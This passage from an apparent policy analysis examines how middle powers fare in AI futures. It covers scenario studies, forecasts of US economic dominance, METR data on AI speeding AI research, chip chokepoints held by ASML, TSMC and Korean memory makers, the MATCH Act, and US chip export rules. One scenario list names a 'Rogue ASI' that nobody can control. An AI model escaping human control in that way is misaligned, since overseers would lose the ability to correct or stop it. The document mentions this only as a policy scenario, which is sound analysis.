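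Europe has the most influence in the Arms Race ending called Multipolar World, because the United States and China need someone else to verify their truce. European inspectors then argue that they cannot monitor systems they do not understand, and win permission to develop advanced AI of their own. The leading powers agree on condition that they jointly oversee Europe's AI supply chains. This is a promising role for a middle power, but it arises only after a blockade of Taiwan and a nuclear standoff. Six of the ten endings do not mention Europe at all.

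The Centre for Future Generations worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its researchers began with 25 factors that might shape AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 possible combinations. They discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with 20 outside experts from academia, civil society and government. They excluded anyone directly affiliated with the AI industry. Two of the experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, came from the AI Futures Project, and the researchers also used *AI 2027*'s compute projections, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

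None of the nine questions is about Europe alone. One is whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, and another is whether the American lead over China is less than a year. Europe appears only as one of the required parties to a global safety agreement. So even in a study meant for European policymakers, the main differences between futures come from what others do.

CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. Its researchers did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought misuse more relevant to policy. The omitted futures may be the best ones for a middle power, because it could run strong models on its own computers without a foreign supplier's permission. CFG assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, so the number that end badly for Europe does not indicate how likely a bad ending is.

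### A workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to discuss scenarios for 2030. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the scenarios and the advice that came out of the discussion.

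They combined five possible rates of progress with two levels of human control and three patterns of competition, making 30 combinations. From these they chose five scenarios, favouring extreme cases that governments tend to neglect:

- **AI Stall:** AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, but people use it much more widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms humans at many tasks and may be one breakthrough away from superintelligence.
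- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more actors have superintelligence they can control.
- **Hyperpower:** A single actor has it.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that anyone could control superintelligence if it arrived soon. They included the two versions in which it can be controlled because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them. In Hypercompetition, anyone who controls a superintelligence has effectively unlimited power over anyone who does not. For a country without a superintelligence, this is close to the ending that Amadori and colleagues describe.

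Middle powers have more to do in the slower scenarios. In Precarious Precipice, most states have their own advanced models, and countries that adopt AI quickly overtake others in wealth and military strength. But a country that adopts it too quickly may put unreliable systems in charge of critical infrastructure, or leave people with little say in important decisions. Competition makes it difficult for any country to choose a safe pace on its own, so middle powers have a direct interest in international coordination on this problem, whether or not they build models.

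The report recommends that governments prepare even if they think the chance of superintelligence within five years is only 5 percent. It calls for the leading powers to cooperate and suggests that, if they refuse, other governments should prepare agreements the leading powers could join later. Countries like Canada could start this work now, though the most serious risks would remain until the leading powers joined.

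Scenarios of this kind age quickly. Britain's Government Office for Science developed a set in 2023 and published it only in 2025, then replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* because AI and geopolitics had changed so much. CFG's Plateau scenario, in which AI progress has largely stopped by late 2026, no longer fits events. In August 2026, *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German study from the appliedAI Institute, gave a 5 percent probability to a plateau over the following 36 months.

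### Who would gain economically

Davidson makes a more extreme economic forecast in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and run it in American data centres. The United States would then dominate the world economy, and he gives 99 percent of world output as an example of how large its share could become.

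Davidson does not derive the 99 percent figure, which would require American output to grow about 300-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The United States now produces roughly a quarter of world output, or about one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. At 99 percent, it would produce 99 dollars for every one produced elsewhere. Getting there would take just over eight years if American output doubled every year and output elsewhere did not grow. It would take about 25 years if the United States grew 30 percent a year and the rest of the world 3 percent, and nearly 90 years if the United States grew 10 percent a year and the rest of the world 3 percent.

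Growth as fast as in the fastest case would require an enormous number of new factories, power stations and robots, as well as better software. Even in CFG's Take-off scenario, world growth only reaches double digits. A country's share of world output can also fall without its people becoming poorer. Davidson notes that citizens of middle powers could become very rich while their countries fell far behind the United States. The greater danger is that the United States could turn its economic lead into military power.

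The same Forethought post includes a counterargument to its own forecast. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity. Companies that make such technologies often keep only a small part of the gains, and competition between AI developers could also push prices down. Users must combine AI with factories, physical labour, expertise, supplier relationships and trusted brands to produce anything valuable. Most of these are outside the United States, so most of the gains might be too.

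If American AI companies kept 20 percent of the gains and three-quarters of the rest arose abroad, other countries would receive 60 percent of the total, but only 15 percent if the companies kept 80 percent. The outcome depends heavily on competition, which could be weak in a market like Big AI's, where three companies have 85 percent. It also depends on how long human expertise and existing factories remain valuable, since a superintelligence with enough robots could replace both. The argument applies only to countries that have access to the models, so most of Davidson's post is a plan for keeping that access.

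### How fast capability becomes power

The fast scenarios and Davidson's forecast depend on two claims: that AI will speed up its own development, and that the country with the best AI will soon be able to turn it into economic and military dominance. Both must be true for a lead in research to decide everything else.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan mainly dispute the second. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. If they are right, a middle power's schools, companies and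 public services matter a great deal, and its government can influence them.

Chatham House also relies on adoption in its case for a more multipolar field, in which smaller countries are better placed to spread and apply AI than to reach the frontier. It suggests that middle powers could work with developers such as Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on smaller, more efficient models that suit countries with little compute. Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that middle powers hope adoption will matter as much as invention, but expresses less confidence that they can control their own AI. If training stays extremely expensive and AI starts to improve AI, the country that invents the best models may keep pulling ahead of those that merely use them well.

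An AI lead may also be slow to produce military power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes the argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Its owner would have to find or intercept nearly all of an enemy's weapons, and a single missed weapon could destroy a city. Cyberattacks are different, because a state doesn't need to reorganise its economy or build new factories to use a model that finds software flaws. An AI lead could therefore become dangerous in this one field years before it gave a country general dominance.

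The evidence for the first claim became much stronger in 2026. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published the same month, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

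Google DeepMind's experience is less clear. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. By late November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

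The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a given delay creates. In Big AI, European models are 12 to 18 months behind the leading ones. If the length of the longest tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the leading models can handle tasks 10 to 32 times as long as the European models can. If doubling took twice as long, the tasks would be only three to six times as long. These figures apply to tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software, and Kapoor and colleagues would expect smaller differences in work that is harder to check. But AI research includes a lot of software work, so a country with older models would fall behind fastest in developing the next ones.

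## Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML, Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's memory makers and several Japanese materials and tool companies make products that American and Chinese developers cannot yet get elsewhere in sufficient quantity. Chatham House calls ASML's position a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands. The Dutch government has had trouble using it that way, mainly because the United States claims a say over where ASML's chipmaking machines go.

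### Market positions and replacement times

ASML delivered 48 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists €4.7 billion of research spending in one year and 5,100 suppliers, which gives some idea of what a competitor would have to match. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

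ASML also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where it competes with Japan's Nikon and Canon. Chinese factories use DUV machines to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

TSMC leads in fabrication because of its experience as much as its equipment. Samsung and Intel buy the same Dutch machines but make few of the leading AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have one serious rival in high-bandwidth memory, the American company Micron, which makes much of its supply in Taiwan and Japan.

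Japanese companies control many small chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing. Lasertec dominates the market for machines that inspect EUV masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. Ajinomoto supplies most of the insulating film used in packaging advanced processors.

| Country | Main product | Market position | Evidence on replacement time |
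|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | ASML is the only seller | ASML needed 13 years to get from prototypes (2006) to mass production of chips (2019) |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging of AI chips | TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips | TSMC's own first plant in Arizona took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix has roughly 60%; Samsung and Micron have most of the rest | Micron broke ground on a memory plant in Idaho in 2022 and expects its first wafers in 2027 |
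| Japan | Chemicals, coating and inspection machines | Dominant in many small markets | Varies widely by product |

The times for Taiwan and South Korea are for experienced companies building another plant. A newcomer would take longer.

In *Asia’s different routes to AI advantage and what Australia must learn*, Kumar (2026) ranks South Korea third among 48 economies in an index of competitiveness across the AI supply chain. Kumar also finds that Japan struggles to turn its industrial strengths into leadership in newer parts of the industry. The index puts China seventh, behind South Korea and Singapore, so a high rank evidently does not mean that a country can build frontier models or put pressure on others.

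### How American law reaches foreign products

A machine assembled in the Netherlands from mostly European parts can still need an American export licence. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs a licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for sales to China. The foreign direct product rule can cover goods made directly with certain American software or technology, as well as goods from a plant whose main equipment is a product of that technology. A chip with no American parts can therefore fall under US law if its designers used American software or its factory used American etching tools, as is the case for almost every advanced chip.

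The US foreign direct product rule lets the American government restrict sales of foreign-made goods produced with American technology. In 2020 the government extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In December 2024 the government applied the rule to high-bandwidth memory, so SK Hynix and Samsung need American permission to sell that memory to China.

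The penalties make the rule hard to ignore. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the US government could fine a company that breaks it, seize the company's assets or cut it off from American technology. ASML could hardly build its machines without that technology, because their light sources come from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary.

Allies have defeated such claims before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that today's case is different, because talks with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on for years and both governments already tolerate American use of the rule to stop smuggling through other countries. European leaders also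 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the chip controls mainly threaten the income of particular companies.

American law is only one of the constraints on these suppliers. ASML depends on Germany's Zeiss for the mirrors in its EUV machines and, as TrendForce notes, on Chinese rare earths for critical components. All four countries also rely on the United States for military protection. A Dutch minister who wanted to withhold machines from American customers would have to consider all of these constraints, as well as the interests of ASML's shareholders.

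### How the Netherlands came to restrict ASML's sales to China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had campaigned against the sale for months. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology. The licence lapsed in 2019 and the government did not renew it.

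The Biden administration then turned to DUV machines. It restricted sales of American chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow, which they agreed to do in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. From September, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced DUV machines, and by the start of 2024 the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence it had already granted. In September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had already restricted under its own rules. This tightened Dutch policy but also returned licensing decisions on those models from American officials to the Dutch government.

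At first the controls did not reduce ASML's sales in China, which rose from roughly €3 billion in 2022 to roughly €10 billion in 2024 as Chinese chipmakers bought the machines they could still get. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. ASML (2026) forecasts total sales of €43–45 billion for 2026, so its Chinese sales would fall from about €10.8 billion to just under €9 billion, while sales elsewhere would grow from about €22 billion to about €35 billion.

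Demand for AI chips has therefore more than made up for the loss so far. This comparison leaves out the EUV machines that ASML could have sold to China since 2019. China also protested against the controls, and Washington remained suspicious. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China.

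### The MATCH Act

The existing controls let ASML and Tokyo Electron maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials may not, and they have watched foreign competitors keep the income. In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act to close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the original version, which gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text offered in committee that month, allows more time:

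1. Within 90 days, US agencies list the key machines that China cannot make in quantity and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
2. American diplomats ask allied suppliers to block sales of those machines to all of China, and to require licences for servicing equipment at the listed factories.
3. Within 240 days, the agencies certify that every allied supplier has complied or name those that have not. The commerce secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
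4. The United States imposes the controls itself on suppliers in the named countries. It can claim authority over any product with more than zero controlled American content.

If an ally complied but US agencies later decided that it had weakened its controls, even just in how it handled licence applications, the agencies would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The revised text expires after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the controls as potentially almost permanent.

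The Dutch government objects to a US bill to curb ASML's sales mainly because it would lose control over its own export policy. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). He has sought help from the European Commission, Germany and France. If the bill passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

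IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) quotes an estimate by ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. At this year's expected sales, that would be €6–7 billion. The estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines, because it looks too high for servicing alone. Servicing and upgrades worldwide brought in 29 percent of ASML's revenue in the first half of 2026, so China would have to account for about half of that business, although it provides only about a fifth of total sales.

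On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. But later that day, congressional negotiators released a defence bill that included it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to lobby against it.

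### South Korea and the memory shortage

AI data centres bought so much memory in 2026 that phones and computers became more expensive. South Korean companies have earned a great deal from this demand. SK Hynix's operating profit had already doubled in 2025, to about 47 trillion won. It is less clear that the South Korean state has gained bargaining power. AI companies secured much of their memory in advance, so the shortage has hurt phone and computer makers most, including Samsung's own phone business. To pressure American AI developers, Seoul would have to order private companies to break contracts with their best customers, and Micron would be willing to take the business.

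In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea's government and companies such as Samsung, SK and Hyundai. OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK that combined orders for memory chips with plans for data centres in South Korea. These deals help the country run AI, but they give it no say over how OpenAI trains or releases its models.

The US government has kept pressing the memory makers. In 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories, and later replaced it with yearly approvals. In January 2026 Lutnick said that memory makers would have to build in the United States or pay a 100 percent tariff. China's lack of high-bandwidth memory shows that a memory embargo can slow an AI programme, but Washington imposed that embargo, using South Korean products.

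### Relocation and Taiwan's protection

TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production in late 2024. In March 2025 the company raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. It expects the finished site to hold about 30 percent of its capacity for the newest chips (2-nanometre and more advanced). Most of the rest would be in Taiwan.

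The United States is still some way from that. The first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, while TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025. A processor made in Arizona may also have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use it.

In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called this impossible.

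Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". The idea is that the United States would defend the island to protect its chip supply, and that China would avoid a war that destroyed factories it also needs. American policy weakens both parts of this argument. With chip factories in Arizona, the United States would lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped, and so would China, because export controls have already deprived it of TSMC's best AI chips.

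The effect on American policy should be gradual. As long as Taiwan has most of the advanced capacity, losing that capacity would still badly damage American AI companies. The United States also had reasons to support Taiwan before it needed Taiwanese chips. The Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for American arms sales, dates from 1979, eight years before TSMC began operating. But the act does not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan, and TSMC's investments have not led to such a commitment.

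### How much delay suppliers could cause

Amadori and colleagues estimate that replacing withheld supplies would take a "handful of years". That seems about right if an experienced company is building an extra memory plant or chip factory, but it is probably too short for EUV machines unless the Chinese project meets its targets.

Within months, an embargo on finished processors or memory would stop new data centres from opening, while an embargo on new chipmaking machines would take much longer to have an effect. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

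Ending maintenance would work faster. IO+ expects Chinese factories to make fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines could stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. Most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's service engineers in China are local hires who could go to work for the factories. Chinese companies can supply some parts, perhaps including lasers for DUV machines, and Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to the best available. Chinese lithography tools lag further behind, so advanced chipmaking in China might stop for some years if ASML's machines broke down.

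Japan has tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea found other sources and subsidised domestic production, and its factories kept running. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Japan had kept approving some shipments, so this was milder than an embargo, but it shows that even a threat to supply can lead a customer to invest in alternatives.

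ASML makes the same argument about China. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told reporters in October that Chinese lithography companies had made little progress and lacked motivation (Caixin, *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单*, 2026). That same week, Dassen warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). Both can be true if Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's machines while they can buy them. But ASML also has billions of euros in Chinese sales to protect, and China was working on its own EUV machine well before the bill appeared.

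Demand strengthens the suppliers' position for the next two years. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Together, those increases would raise capacity by 69 percent, but ASML does not expect its planned supply to fully meet demand in either year (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). Chipmakers have few spare machines, so an interruption now would hurt them more than it would if demand were weak. Several suppliers acting together could plausibly cause a delay of a year or two, but a single government would face retaliation alone and could permanently lose the business.

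### What the suppliers have received

Taiwan has pledged to invest $250 billion in the United States, South Korea $350 billion and Japan $550 billion, a total of $1.15 trillion. In return, Washington lowered tariffs it had recently imposed or threatened. These agreements cover far more than chips, so they are a poor measure of what chip supply is worth, but they suggest that supplying chips did not exempt any of the three from American pressure.

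The Netherlands joined a US chip pact in June 2026, while its ministers were lobbying against the MATCH Act. ASML's closest tie to an AI developer is with France's Mistral, in which it invested €1.3 billion in 2025. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the partnership lets the company build AI into its products, according to TipRanks. ASML paid for this access itself, and Mistral's models are less capable than the frontier models.

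South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands had defence treaties with the United States long before AI chips mattered, and Taiwan still has none. Japan has relied on a variety of sources to protect its access to AI. According to Chatham House, it uses Nvidia chips, American cloud services and frontier models, and also pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Chatham House advises supplier countries to ask AI companies for guaranteed long-term access to models in exchange for what they supply. The need for such guarantees became clearer in June 2026, when allies lost access to Anthropic's Fable model, which ChinaTalk counts among their grievances against the United States.

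## The 2025 US chip export rule that sorted countries into three groups, and what followed it

Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies help to make AI chips, but the US government claims the right to decide who may buy them. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three groups according to how many advanced chips they could buy. In May, the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it.

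The rule had two conflicting aims. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the administration wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", so it had to let American companies sell chips abroad. It also wanted to keep them from China, whose companies could buy or rent them through other countries.

### The three groups

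The first group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies based in these countries could buy unlimited chips without a licence once they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent them out for certain kinds of training.

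Australia therefore had the best terms available to any foreign country. However, the exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips were going. A Singaporean company building a data centre in Sydney would still have needed a licence, though officials would normally have granted it.

The middle group had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, would normally approve sales to these countries up to a limit for each country and refuse them after that.

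BIS would normally refuse all sales to the third group, which was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were the main targets. But the embargo list long predates the concern about AI, so the group also included countries such as Somalia and the Central African Republic. The same policy applied to companies headquartered in any of these countries, wherever they operated.

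### Why allies fell outside the first group

The first group left out 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27. The rule's preamble referred in general terms to safeguards against diversion and the strength of a country's technology industry, but it did not explain why particular countries were left out.

Countries evidently did not need a defence treaty to be in the top group, and having one did not guarantee a place. Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no treaty, were both included, while Poland was left out even though it spends a larger share of its output on defence than any other NATO member. The list fits industrial importance better, since it included every country with a major chokepoint in chipmaking. It also left out every state that had joined the EU since 2004, as well as Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Some of these countries have small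 customs services and little experience of policing advanced technology, which may have worried American officials, but that is a weak reason to treat Portugal differently from Spain.

The split was especially awkward inside the EU's single market. A company can normally send goods from Berlin to Warsaw as freely as from Berlin to Munich, but under the rule, sending advanced chips to a Polish buyer could have required permission from the US government.

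### What the limit meant in chips

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could buy up to 790 million TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 through 2027. Poland, for example, could buy about 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

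xAI had opened its Colossus site in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s and was already doubling it. Poland's three-year limit was therefore half of what one American company had installed at one site in a few months. It was still enough for serious work. Meta had trained Llama 3.1, one of the best open-weight models of 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s. But the frontier moved on quickly, and Colossus 2 now has as much compute as 22 such national limits.

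The limit also had large exceptions, as the table shows.

| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in the rule | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 |
| Approved "national" operator, per company per country, by 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |
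| Approved "universal" operator from a first-group country | 7% of the company's own AI compute in any one country | Depends on the company |

Chips belonging to approved operators did not count towards the national limit, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms. Microsoft or Amazon could therefore have built a site in Poland with more chips than all the country's ordinary licences combined would have allowed. Universal operators could place up to a quarter of their AI compute outside the first group of countries, and American ones had to keep at least half in the United States.

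Approved operators had to meet the security standard for sensitive US government cloud services, avoid ties to the Chinese military, report their chips to BIS twice a year and accept inspections. National operators also had to disclose their customers, and their government needed an arrangement with Washington. Even then, an operator could run the most advanced closed models in a middle-group country but needed further permission to train them there. A country in this group could therefore have hosted a large amount of American AI, but would have struggled to attract companies to build it there.

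### Objections and rescission

The European Commission protested on the day the rule was published that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia objected to the loss of sales. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that buyers in countries such as Poland, India and Singapore would doubt their future supply and turn to China.

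Smith's argument was stronger as a prediction about trust than about chips. Huawei could not make enough chips for China, let alone for 120 other countries. Most of those countries also had so few AI chips that they were unlikely to reach their limit by 2027. The limit mattered mainly to a few countries with large plans, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

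The replacement took 18 months, during which the old rule remained in the regulations. This left companies unsure about provisions that had only restated earlier policy, such as the requirement for a licence to sell chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS did not confirm that this requirement still applied until 31 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), and officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap.

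### Individual deals and the American AI exports programme

After May 2025 the administration negotiated with countries one at a time. The United Arab Emirates got the largest agreement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also allowed Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That was more than one and a half times the old national limit, though well below what an approved operator could have installed by 2027.

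Negotiation favours countries with more to offer, such as the Gulf states, which could promise large investments in the United States. A published limit would apply equally to Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Individual deals also depend on the goodwill of the administration that signed them, which can change its mind quickly. In 2025 it required licences to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

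In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps the groups it chooses with finance and diplomacy. This could help a country that lacks the engineers to assemble a system from separate parts, but it would then depend on American suppliers at every layer and find it harder to replace any one of them.

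### The chip rules in force in December 2026

The promised replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, has no national limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it removes most of the Diffusion Rule and restores an older requirement for a licence to sell advanced chips to certain groups of countries, including China and much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It extends this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sold there could end up in Chinese hands. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can still receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction.

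| Country | Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | Rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No limit on quantity | No general licence requirement |
| Poland, India, Kenya | National limit | No general licence requirement |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil | National limit | Licence, unless the recipient is American |
| United Arab Emirates | National limit | Licence |
| China | Sales normally refused | Licence, also for chips in foreign data centres that serve its companies on a large scale |

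The last entry is the main new rule. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the original Colossus, and BIS counts linked sites together. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

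This could hurt South-East Asia, where Chinese customers use many of the chips. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) suggests the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. American companies may take over some of the capacity, which would make the region's data centres even more dependent on the United States.

The two administrations' policies were closer than the rescission suggested. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the Diffusion Rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. Both rules make it easiest to put chips abroad when an American company owns them. The newer rule is less restrictive for most countries because it targets particular countries and customers instead of starting from a worldwide licence requirement.

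### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to make the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, less dependent on China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026, and Norway became the fifteenth signatory in May. Ten more signatures in June brought the total to 25. One was the European Union's, although France had at first opposed joining, according to Brookings.

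Members commit to cooperate but take on few specific duties. On 15 November 2026, ten of them also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains, AI adoption and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out these commitments. The State Department had announced a $250 million fund in March, but the outlet could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or officials had spent. The full sum would be less than 1 percent of what Colossus 2 has cost so far.

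Plans for some members are more concrete. The Philippines joined in April, and the State Department announced a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone there the same day, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Panama, which did not sign the San Francisco text, is the proposed site of a $50 million system for checking cargo.

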